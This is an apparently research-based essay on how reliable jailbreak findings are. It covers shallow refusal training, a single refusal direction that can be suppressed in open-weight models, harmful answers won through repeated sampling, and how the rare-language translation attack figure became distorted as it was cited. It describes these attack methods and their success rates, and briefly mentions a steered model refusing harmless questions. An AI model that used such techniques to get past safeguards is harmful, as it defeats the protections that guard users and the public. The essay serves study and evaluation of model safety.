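Suppose only two openings are possible, "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the trained model gives them 1% and 99%. With natural logarithms, D, the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model, is about 1.54. Thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the base model might split its probability 65% to 35% between two words, and the trained model 60% to 40%. D is then about 0.005, so safety training has barely changed the model's predictions at that point.

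The real results were similar. For both models, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Two other experiments gave consistent results. When the researchers made the base version of Llama 2 begin with a stock refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. So a model with no safety training can look fairly safe if it starts with the right words. Conversely, when the safety-trained version had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

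Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example responses have no reason to write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Later training rewards or penalises the model's own responses, and once its responses to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, the model gets hardly any practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

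The evidence supports the word "mainly". A model that produces harmful content 57% of the time after such a start still avoids it 43% of the time. Safety training can't account for all of that 43%, because the base version also avoided harmful content in about 31% of its ordinary answers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing safety training as "confined to early output tokens", and names no models in that passage.

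Developers can also make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 further training that included 256 examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful response were supplied, the rate of harmful content fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training examples closely resembled this test, which makes the improvement look larger than it is, but the success rate of machine-searched suffixes on AdvBench also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model lost little of its general helpfulness. Training on harmful data could still undo its refusals, though often less thoroughly than before.

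*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppressed unsafe text further into the responses of three models than a standard method did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 under the standard method. Even the standard method therefore had some effect well beyond the start of a response.

A model may also continue to recognise harm in its answer after it has failed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity partway through harmful answers, after inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The activity at that marker distinguished harmful text from harmless text more clearly as the answer grew longer, so the models were apparently getting better at detecting the harm while they continued to write it.

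The first few tokens also help explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour over the first five tokens. The penalty reduced Llama 2's attack success rate from 88.9% to 4.6% after training on harmful examples, and from 23.4% to 3.2% after training on conversation summaries. Gemma showed a similar benefit with harmful examples. A company that offers fine-tuning could use such a penalty, but anyone who has the weights can train without it.

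Outsiders can't repeat the token-by-token comparison on most closed models, because it requires the probabilities from both the trained and the base version. The comparison would also be harder to interpret on models that reason in writing before answering, since their first tokens are no longer the start of the reply.

### One direction inside the model

Each layer of a model produces its own long list of activations as the model reads a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these lists over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

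direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

If each list had only two numbers, the averages might be (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, and the averages differ in many of them, but the difference still defines a single direction. A researcher can measure how far any request's activations lie along that direction.

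Arditi and colleagues calculated such a difference at many points in each of 13 open-weight models, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they kept the difference that most affected refusals in a separate set of requests while changing other behaviour as little as possible. Suppressing this direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the subject could be dangerous.

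The researchers counted refusals by keyword matching, but they also used a classifier to check whether the responses were harmful, so garbled output can't explain the result. They tested thirteen models, many more than most claims about jailbreaks are based on. The size of the effect depended on the set-up. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 159 HarmBench requests with the direction suppressed.

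| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2-13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2-70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for misuse, because anyone with the weights can leave out the system prompt. The left-hand column is more useful for understanding how refusals work. With its usual prompt, Llama 2-70B gave harmful answers to less than 5% of the requests even though the researchers had suppressed the direction that supposedly controls refusal, so something else must have kept it from answering. Llama 2's prompt contains safety instructions, but Arditi and colleagues found that its wording alone did not explain the difference between the two families.

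"A single direction" can mean that changing one direction is enough to stop most refusals, or that only one such direction exists. The 2024 experiments support the first meaning, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) contradicts the second. The paper searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for groups of directions that control refusal. It found a group in every model, built from up to five independent directions, and the sampled mixtures of those directions also affected refusals. This replicates the practical finding on newer models and shows that the original direction was one of many that would have worked.

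Models also refuse for different reasons. A request may be harmful, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed, with the safety-related ones closer to each other than to the rest. Yet strengthening or weakening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and wrongly refusing harmless requests. The paper suggests that the different kinds of refusal have a common core, which would explain why one direction can seem to be the whole mechanism.

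The 2024 direction may also measure more than refusal, because a contrast between harmful and harmless requests can pick up the model's recognition of harm as well as its decision to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues summarise 2025 work by Zhao and others that found separate directions for recognising harm and refusing. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still registered the request as harmful, which fits the later finding that small models often detect harm in rare languages without refusing.

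Researchers still cite the simple version. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) says that a single direction mediates refusal in language models, without limiting the claim to the models tested. It then measures the direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B by comparing requests the model refused with requests it didn't. This is a sensible way to study refusal, but it differs from the measurement in the study the paper cites.

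The belief that refusals are easily undone has held up well for open-weight models, because someone with the weights can remove most refusals without retraining the model. This doesn't help a person who can only send text to a closed model.

### Asking the same question again

Refusals can also fail without anyone retraining the model, altering its activations or rewording the request. For example, a 2023 attack by Huang and colleagues varied a model's sampling settings and counted the best of 392 responses to each request.

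Qi and colleagues replicated the finding when they repeated the attack on Llama 2-7B. Its success rate was 84.3% on the original study's requests and 54.9% on their own 330, so the choice of requests can change the result by about 30 points. The rates were much lower, at 1.0% and 11.3%, on the version of Llama 2 with deeper safety training.

Ordinary settings are enough. Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. All three of their judges scored the model at zero when it gave one response per request, but their scores differed widely when it gave 100.

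| Judge | Requests with a success in 100 responses |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Rubric judge | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

The 100% means very little, because if just 5% of the model's responses happened to contain none of the listed refusal phrases, more than 99% of requests would produce at least one such response in 100 tries.

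The 50% could in principle also come from errors. If the rubric judge scored every response and wrongly passed 0.7% of the harmless ones, about half of the requests would count as successes even if every response were harmless. Errors are unlikely to explain the whole figure, since a person reading informally also found successes for about 21 of the 50 requests and mostly agreed with the rubric judge. But that reader had no written criteria, and no one else checked the labels. The 50% could also be too low, because the researchers used the classifier's scoring model to pick the best response to each request, and it may have missed some that were more harmful.

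With only 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 14 points either way. Llama 2-7B will probably answer between a quarter and two-thirds of such requests eventually if someone asks each one 100 times. Chouldechova and colleagues got a higher rate, 83%, from the same model, but they used a high temperature and a different judge.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible, though they call this a hypothesis. Their result covers only one small model from 2023. Newer models may be much more consistent, but they don't seem to be perfectly so. The most resistant model in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest failed about three times per 1,000 attempts. The contestants were trying to break the models, so simply repeating a request would presumably succeed less often.

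The belief that refusals are easily undone can understate the risk as well as exaggerate it. It suggests that a model is safe if it refuses an obviously harmful request and nobody has tampered with it. But a model that gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in every 100 tries would still refuse on the first try 99% of the time, so a single refusal does almost nothing to distinguish it from a model that never answers. Even 100 refusals in a row would happen 37% of the time with the unsafe model. A tester would need about 300 to bring that below 5%, and the result would cover only one wording of one request.

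## How conditions are lost as a finding is repeated

People who say that rare languages defeat safety training often cite a success rate of 79%. That number comes from a test of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which engaged with 79% of 520 harmful requests in at least one of four rare languages, given one try in each. Later accounts often leave out the model version, the date, the loose definition of success, or the fact that the figure combines results from four languages. A handful of examples can illustrate these omissions but can't establish how common they are.

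### The abstract and the author's own summary

The original paper's abstract already omits some of the conditions. Yong and colleagues write there that GPT-4 "provides actionable items" toward a harmful goal 79% of the time. They don't mention that this figure combines four languages, or which version of GPT-4 they tested. Most readers would take 79% as the chance that a request in a rare language succeeds, but that chance averaged about 35%. The wording also overstates how useful a successful reply had to be, since a reply could count as a bypass for encouraging the harmful aim without proposing any action.

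Yong and colleagues end their abstract by warning that the weakness puts all users of language models at risk. They tested only one model, and in the limitations section they leave other models to future work.

The paper's results section explains the combined figure but follows it with a comparison that is easy to misread. It says that every high- and mid-resource language had a success rate below 15% "individually". This is correct, but the 79% is a combined rate. Combined in the same way, the rates were 11% for the four high-resource languages and 22% for the four mid-resource ones. When someone repeats the comparison without the word "individually", readers can't tell that it sets four tries against one.

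In February 2024, Yong summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. According to the introduction, translating requests into "low-resource languages such as Zulu" gets harmful help nearly 80% of the time. The rate for Zulu alone was 53%. Further down, Yong names the exact model version and explains that the attacker can choose a different language for each request. Yong worked on the experiment and understood these conditions, so they were probably left out of the introduction because they don't fit easily into one sentence, and a one-sentence version is the easiest to repeat.

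### Press reports

ITPro's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT* kept more of the conditions than most of the coverage. It gives 79% as the combined rate for four languages, along with those for the other two groups, and notes that Hmong and Guarani often produced incomprehensible replies. But it doesn't name the model version, and it dates the paper to January 2024, about three months after the paper first appeared.

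Other outlets simplified the number in different ways. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported 79 percent "for rare languages such as Zulu or Scottish Gaelic". Tech Newsday's *Language manipulation puts AI safety at risk, researchers warn* (2023) put the success rate in the low-resource languages at nearly half. That is about right for Zulu and Scots Gaelic, but the rates for Hmong and Guarani were 29% and 16%. Both outlets' figures were well above the average for a single rare language.

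Tech.co reported a 79% success rate against ChatGPT, but the experiment tested only one version of GPT-4. The article also says that "chatbots will complete" such requests, which extends the result to chatbots in general. It does mention that the answers may be nonsense and that the method works much less well in languages such as Hebrew and Thai.

Some accounts of a finding rely on other accounts. SoS-VO's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT*, on a security research website, summarises ITPro's story under ITPro's headline. Its readers would have to go back to the paper to find a condition that ITPro left out, such as the model version.

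### Two attempts to repeat the result

Two news outlets tried the method themselves. According to BGR's *ChatGPT ‘hack’ that used uncommon languages to get banned info* (2024), The Register sent GPT-4 a dangerous request in Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 answered, but the start of its answer sounded like nonsense when translated. When BGR's reporter sent the same request to ChatGPT, it refused, and the reporter concluded that OpenAI seemed to have fixed the problem. Tech.co had treated The Register's answer as confirmation that the method worked.

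These attempts are very weak evidence either way. In the original experiment, GPT-4 engaged with 43% of the Scots Gaelic requests and rejected 45%. If two independent attempts had those chances, one would succeed and the other would fail with a refusal

2 × 0.43 × 0.45 ≈ 39%

of the time, which is more often than any other pair of outcomes. The calculation is rough because the 43% and 45% are averages over many requests, while the two outlets tried the same one. Still, both results are what one might expect if nothing had changed since the experiment.

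A slightly larger test would have been much more informative. If BGR had sent four different requests in Scots Gaelic and received four refusals, that would have been fairly good evidence of a change, because it would happen only about 4% of the time at the old refusal rate of 45%.

BGR's reporter also asked ChatGPT whether the answer would be different in English, and it replied that it couldn't help with such requests in any language. The reply describes ChatGPT's safeguards without testing them, since a model that refuses in only some languages could easily give the same reply.

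### An entry in a vulnerability database

Promptfoo's *Low-Resource Language Jailbreak* is an entry in a public database of language model weaknesses. It names the tested version of GPT-4 and states that independent reproduction "is not documented". It gives no success rate, so it avoids the problem of the combined 79%, but it also gives no test date and mentions no re-tests.

The biggest change is in the description of affected systems. The entry defines these as language models safety-trained mostly on data in high-resource languages, and adds that the paper demonstrated the weakness on GPT-4. This definition probably covers most large models, including some on which plain translation has little effect.

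The entry also assumes that uneven training data causes the weakness, which Yong and colleagues suggested but did not test. A developer who reads the entry has good reason to test rare languages but cannot tell from it whether the attack is likely to work on a current model.

### Citations in research papers

Studies of medical research have found that citations can make a claim look better supported without adding any evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. According to the claim, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and the protein injures them. Greenberg mapped the citations among 242 papers that discussed this claim and found several kinds of distortion:

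- citation bias: authors neglect papers that refute or weaken the claim
- amplification: papers with no data on the claim repeat it, so the number of papers behind it grows while the evidence stays the same
- invention: authors turn a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it as one

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in research on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a network of 72 studies, a paper questioning whether the surgery works had only two citations, while the studies favouring it cited each other heavily.

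Amplification is the easiest of these to find in the history of the 79% figure, because the press reports and the database entry spread the claim without testing it properly. Amplification also happens in research papers. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* that "state-of-the-art models are highly susceptible" to translation attacks. They cite Yong and colleagues and two other early studies, whose main results are for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The sentence was roughly true of GPT-4 in 2023, but by the time the paper appeared in June 2026, "state-of-the-art" referred to different models.

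Shah and colleagues did run a large experiment of their own, but it measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts. They tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. For each prompt, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to two prewritten replies, one agreeing with the user and one not. The models agreed more often in languages almost absent from their training. This is evidence of a multilingual weakness, but it doesn't show whether translating a harmful request gets past refusals, because the models never wrote an answer.

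The August 2026 review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* contrasts a 79% success rate on GPT-4 with rates "below 15%" for high-resource languages. It omits the word "individually" from the original sentence and doesn't say that the 79% is a combined rate. The "below 15%" claim is still true when both groups get four tries, because the combined rate for high-resource languages was 11%. It would have been false if the review had included mid-resource languages, as the original sentence did, because their combined rate was 22%.

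The review used a systematic procedure to select its 50 papers from about 1,500, but that doesn't guarantee that it describes each one fully. It summarises a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues, which tested two jailbreak methods in ten languages, as showing that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable. This appears to be the same study that found plain translation had little effect on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, a result the summary omits.

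This might be citation bias, or it might result from summarizing a long paper in one sentence. We can't tell which from a few examples. Greenberg could show bias because the study covered the whole network of papers on one claim, including critical papers that others could have cited but didn't. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of translation attacks.

The clearest example of invention is in the December 2025 paper by Said and Sani. They write that the 79% figure was "effectively proving" that rare languages gave access to abilities that safety training had not covered. This presents an explanation that Yong and colleagues only proposed as something their experiment had established. Said and Sani's introduction gives a different explanation, that the models of 2023 understood too little of the translated requests to refuse them. The 2023 experiment couldn't show which of these rival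 explanations was correct.

Said and Sani otherwise handle the finding well. They date the weakness to 2023, say that developers have begun to fix it, and test whether three newer models still have it, with mixed results.

A March 2026 benchmark paper in *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) credits Yong and colleagues with showing the effect in "GPT-4 and other frontier models". If this refers to their 2023 paper, the other models have been added, because that experiment tested only GPT-4. Yong has co-written other work on multilingual safety, so the citation could be to a different paper. Either way, a reader who associates Yong's name with the 79% figure would think the figure applied to several leading models.

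### How the correction is repeated

Some papers do keep the date and cite newer tests. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026), an audit of safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, attributes the early results to a "2023-era model". It also cites the re-test by Marx and Dunaiski, which found that plain translation into four African languages seldom worked.

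The audit also shows the value of checking the original source. Onuoha and colleagues compared descriptions of datasets with the methods sections of the papers that introduced those datasets. For two datasets, other descriptions implied that native speakers had written the material, but according to the methods sections, people had written it in English and then machine-translated it.

The audit by Onuoha and colleagues repeats an error about the models. They write that an attack in Swahili drew unsafe responses about 83% of the time in 2023, and that developers have since largely closed off plain translation attacks. But the 83% figure comes from tests that added a jailbreak prompt, so it doesn't measure plain translation attacks. Marx and Dunaiski had made the same mistaken comparison three months earlier, and the audit probably took it from them.

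The re-test lost other conditions too. Onuoha and colleagues describe the models in their audit as "2026-era", but all seven came out in 2024 or 2025. They also report that conversations spread over several messages succeeded between 42% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and language, but that range is for Swahili alone. In Zulu and Xhosa, the lowest rate for any model was 21.8%. They say such conversations work about as well in these languages as in English, although the average success rate was 73% in English and less than 50% in both Zulu and Xhosa.

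The audit builds an argument on these details. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that developers fixed plain translation because it was easy to benchmark, but not longer conversations, for which there is little good test data in African languages. They say this explanation fits their findings but don't claim to have proven it. However, the large drop in Swahili that they are trying to explain comes from the mistaken comparison.

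A well-known story about spinach has a similar history. In the usual version, scientists in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point and recorded ten times the true amount of iron, giving spinach an undeserved reputation. Ole Bjørn Rekdal's article "Academic Urban Legends", discussed on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), found that the decimal point story was itself full of errors and unsupported statements.

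Early figures for the iron in spinach were too high, but the popular explanation for the error had no good evidence behind it. In a passage quoted in the forum post *academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, Rekdal says that numerous authors had copied the explanation from a vague account by a writer named Hamblin, who gave no documentation for it. Rekdal found it more convincing that the figures came from contaminated samples or from confusing dried spinach with fresh.

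The correction to the 79% figure has the same weakness. It is probably right about many newer models, but it relies partly on the mistaken Swahili comparison. People may be less inclined to check a correction because it seems to come from someone who has already checked the facts.

A correction can also become too broad. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation "no longer effectively bypasses LLM safety guardrails", without limiting this to the models they tested or mentioning that they used only 47 requests. Later results in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) show why those limits matter. The paper reports success rates for translated requests on leading open-weight models, five of which appear in this table.

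| Language | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss | Olmo-32B | Llama-70B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Bengali | 0.2% | 0.3% | 25.1% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Amharic | 0.6% | 2.3% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Zulu | 1.2% | 3.1% | 15.2% | 7.6% | 5.9% |

Translated requests almost never succeeded on Qwen-27B, but about a quarter of the Bengali requests succeeded on Olmo-32B. A statement that translation attacks no longer work would describe Qwen-27B well but Olmo-32B poorly.

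The results don't support the original belief either. The Zulu rates are all far below the 53% measured on GPT-4, although the requests and scoring differ. Olmo-32B was nearly as vulnerable in Arabic, which has plenty of text online, as in Zulu, and it was less vulnerable in Amharic than in either. If the model is more willing than the others to answer harmful requests, some of its vulnerability may have little to do with translation.

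Onuoha and colleagues also list a result that conflicts with their statement that the problem is largely closed. In January 2026, Faruna tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 requests in each of five languages. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, but about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

Those numbers also depend on how the test was run. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages used role-play, historical settings or similar framing. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of language with that of a common jailbreak technique. Faruna's judge also looked for refusal phrases in English, so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance, as Faruna acknowledges. Onuoha and colleagues cited the Hausa result within five months of its publication. They report the small number of requests but not the difference in framing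 or the kind of judge, which readers would need to interpret the result.

### How repeated claims become accepted

*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* treats "canonization", in which a finding becomes part of a field's received wisdom, as a separate step from publication. The harm done by an invalid finding and the usefulness of a valid one both depend largely on whether the field takes the finding up.

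Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled mathematically how a research community comes to accept a claim as fact. In their model, the community starts with some confidence in the claim and adjusts it after each published result, but journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones. Under these conditions, false claims can often become accepted as fact unless researchers publish enough of the negative results.

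An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that experiments detect a true effect 80% of the time and wrongly report a false one 5% of the time. Readers who take published results at face value should then multiply the odds that the claim is true by

0.80 / 0.05 = 16

after a positive result, and by

0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

after a negative one. If the claim is false and every result gets published, only 5% of the results will be positive, and confidence will soon collapse. But suppose that journals publish every positive result and only one in twenty negative ones. About half of the published results will then be positive. Each positive result raises the odds by more than a negative one lowers them, so confidence in the false claim will tend to grow. With these numbers, researchers would need to publish about 9% of the negative results to stop that from happening.

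The history of the 79% figure only partly fits this model. It treats claims as permanently true or false, whereas a claim about "GPT-4" or "frontier models" can be true one year and false the next as developers replace the models. The original result also wasn't a false positive, since another group measured similar rates for the languages both had tested. Most of the papers and articles that repeated the figure contained no new experiment, so they shouldn't have changed anyone's confidence in it.

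Suppose a reader initially gives a claim one chance in eleven of being true, and a positive result is 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One positive result should raise the probability to about 62%. If the reader then sees a review cite the same result and counts it as a separate finding, the probability rises to 96%, although there is still only one experiment. Repeated citation can thus produce unwarranted confidence even when nobody has hidden a negative result.

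Nissen and colleagues found that true and false claims would be easier to tell apart if negative results became easier to publish as a claim neared acceptance. Researchers have published several results that count against the general rule about translation attacks. These results can correct the belief only if people who repeat the 79% figure also read and cite them.

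## Why outdated claims are seldom corrected

Hardly anyone who repeats the 79% figure for rare languages can still check it. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due to go offline, gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and by November the model was no longer among the pending shutdowns. Researchers can still test whether rare languages get past the refusals of newer models, but they can't find out how much help GPT-4's Zulu answers gave unless someone kept the original replies.

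### Models that disappear or change

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model. The table lists shutdown dates for OpenAI models used in some well-known tests.

| Test | OpenAI model | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| Rare languages, 2023 | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | October 23, 2026 |
| Persuasion, 2025 | GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 |
| Persuasion, 2026 | GPT-5 mini | December 11, 2026 |
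| Past-tense rewording, 2025 | GPT-5.1 | April 1, 2027 |

The 2026 persuasion study came out in May, so other researchers have had about seven months to repeat its GPT-5 mini results. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown, but developers are not generally entitled to it.

The same is true beyond jailbreak research. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one that the company had retired or scheduled for retirement by June 2026, and 34.3% used at least one that had already been shut down. For 1,348 papers, or about 7%, all the closed models they used from these companies had been shut down. Only 14% of mentions gave the exact version,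 so the researchers often had to infer a retirement date from a general name such as "GPT-4".

A model can even be retired before the paper about it comes out. A third of the 172 biomedical papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after its retirement in October 2025, according to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026).

Providers can also change a model without changing its name. *Language Models as a Service* (2023) found that providers documented such changes poorly and that users had reported sudden shifts in behaviour. It suggested running the same tests on a model continuously, which is expensive. OpenAI now offers fixed versions and says it won't alter them in ways that affect their output. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*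 that it isn't clear how well this holds in practice.

Open-weight models avoid these problems only if the researcher keeps a copy and can run it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) used a commercial hosting service to test how consistently eight open models identified the structure of a prompt. The service withdrew four of the eight within ten weeks. The largest had 675 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer.

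### Withheld prompts, missing settings and new judges

Jailbreak researchers often withhold their prompts and the models' replies because other people could misuse them. *JailbreakBench* (2024) describes this reluctance and offers a public repository of prompts, replies and judges' verdicts as an alternative. Some researchers can't share that much. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper about protecting open-weight models from attempts to remove their safety training, releases code and numerical verdicts but withholds the trained models, the harmful text and some details of the attacks.

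Withholding the replies seems a reasonable precaution, and outsiders can still recalculate the reported rates, but they can't read a reply and decide whether it deserved its score. Souly's team had to regenerate GPT-4's Scots Gaelic answer to see that it contained nothing useful.

Missing settings and incomplete code are more ordinary obstacles to reproducing a study. Angermeir and colleagues looked at 85 software engineering papers that used language models. Of these, 18 used OpenAI models and seemed to provide everything needed to repeat the work. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. None of the five reproduced fully, though two seemed to reproduce in part. Dong and colleagues cite this as a failure to reproduce any of 85 studies, but nobody had tried to reproduce most of them.

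Ordinary software has similar problems. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), researchers failed to reproduce 32 of 150 published software vulnerabilities. In 22 of those cases they couldn't rebuild the necessary environment, often because the vulnerable version was unavailable, and in eight the original report was incomplete.

The judge model may also become unavailable. GPT-4o has been a common judge in jailbreak tests, and OpenAI will shut down its remaining standard versions on January 14, 2027. A researcher can give the same scoring instructions to a newer model, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that evidence of a judge's accuracy doesn't automatically apply when the underlying model changes. A lower jailbreak success rate could mean that the target model improved or that the new judge is stricter. Scoring some of the old replies with the new judge would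 help distinguish between these explanations, if anyone saved the replies.

Testing in rare languages also requires paying fluent readers to rate the responses. At the price per response that Souly and colleagues paid for human ratings in English, rating all 6,240 responses from the 2023 test of twelve languages would cost about $11,500. The real cost would probably be higher, since few people who take such work read Hmong or Guarani. Rating English translations is cheaper, but a translation may not show whether the original made sense to a speaker.

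### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI

Much of the work of repeating a jailbreak experiment is programming, and AI can now do most of that. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a jailbreak paper into code that anyone with the system can run.

One AI model reads the paper, including its appendices, and writes a detailed plan with the steps, prompt templates and default settings. A second model writes the code and checks that it runs. A third compares the code with the plan line by line and returns it for correction if anything is missing or different. If the paper's original code is public, the models use it to fill in details the paper leaves out. The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

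The system then tests the attack under the paper's conditions, using the same request set, the same target model and, where practical, the same judge. If the success rate is more than 10 points below the published one, a longer-running AI agent looks for the cause and revises the code once.

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks from 26 papers. They had usable official code for 22 and rebuilt the other eight from the text alone. On average, the new attack success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, and the typical gap was just under 6 points. Past-tense rewording, for example, succeeded on 83.9% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with the published 88%.

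The average is about 2 points too high because only attacks that fell well short got another round of revision. The selection was also limited to papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. Even so, 18 of the 30 rates came within 5 points of the original, which is good evidence that published success rates usually reflect what the researchers measured.

The reproduction by Fang and colleagues is much weaker evidence that the attacks produce useful harmful answers. They kept each paper's definition of success and usually its type of judge, so a lenient judge would inflate both the original success rate and the reproduced one. Their results are compatible with Souly and colleagues' view that jailbreak developers often exaggerate how effective their methods are.

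### When the reproduction is at fault

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the official code to measure how much it helps. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, while the published average was 77.0%. They chose the five partly because some had exceeded their published rates, so the benefit may be smaller for a typical attack. Two attacks gained only about 5 points, while a complicated one that works over several messages gained 48.6 points and reached 100%.

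Someone who rebuilt that last attack from the text alone would have measured a success rate of about 51%. They could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the original researchers had exaggerated or that OpenAI had partly fixed the weakness.

The extra round of revision supports the same conclusion. It reduced the average shortfall on six attacks with large shortfalls from 16.2 to 7.6 points, and five of the six improved, so much of the apparent failure had come from the new code. For the sixth attack, the code already matched the original, and the rate stayed 16 points too low. Fang and colleagues suspect differences in message formatting, output limits or the provider's service, but they did not isolate the cause.

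The skill of whoever does the reproduction matters too. When Fang and colleagues gave the planning job to a weaker model, the success rate of the same complicated attack fell from 100% to 46%. With no plan, it was 94%, so the weaker model's plan was worse than none. Each figure comes from one run, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 54 points.

People also make this kind of mistake. In *Fabien's Shortform*, Fabien tested a published defence and later added a correction to the write-up. Fabien had relied on the automated judge, whereas the developers had also filtered the responses by hand to get the original results, as the paper explicitly stated.

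Sarkar had to withdraw a negative finding for a different reason. A DeepSeek model had returned nothing usable in 27 recorded attempts, and Sarkar had concluded that it was inaccessible. More likely, Sarkar's program had stopped waiting too soon. By the time Sarkar noticed this, the service had retired the model, so nobody could check.

A failed reproduction is thus weak evidence against a claim until the researcher has ruled out simple errors, preferably with help from the people who made the claim. The same is true of a re-test on a newer model, where an old attack may score zero just because its settings are wrong for that model. Running the rebuilt attack on the original model first would show whether the code works, but this is impossible once that model has been retired.

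### Credit for attacks and for corrections

Researchers may also have little reason to check whether old attacks still work. The usual explanation is that they can publish a new attack but get very little credit for showing that an old one has stopped working. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly argument and anecdote.

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 essay in the ICLR Blogposts series, Rando complains that academics compete for slightly higher success rates instead of looking for new kinds of weakness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly argues that researchers prioritize record scores against proprietary models over reproducible work. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues add that careless evaluation had already slowed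 progress on simpler problems, such as small changes that fool an image classifier. These are researchers' informed opinions, but none establishes how often null results go unpublished.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in a position paper that major machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can correct or remove a flawed paper after publication. Critics can post public comments, write a blog post or publish in a less prominent venue. The position paper mentions a researcher who found that a widely used method had been badly tuned in a comparison with a new one. The researcher believed that a paper about this would bring no credit, and reported it only on Twitter.

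Schaeffer and colleagues also mention a published critique that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. This is only one pair of papers, and a critique would normally attract fewer citations than a popular original, so the gap doesn't establish that corrections are generally ignored. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their case rest on anecdotes and personal experience, because little peer-reviewed evidence exists.

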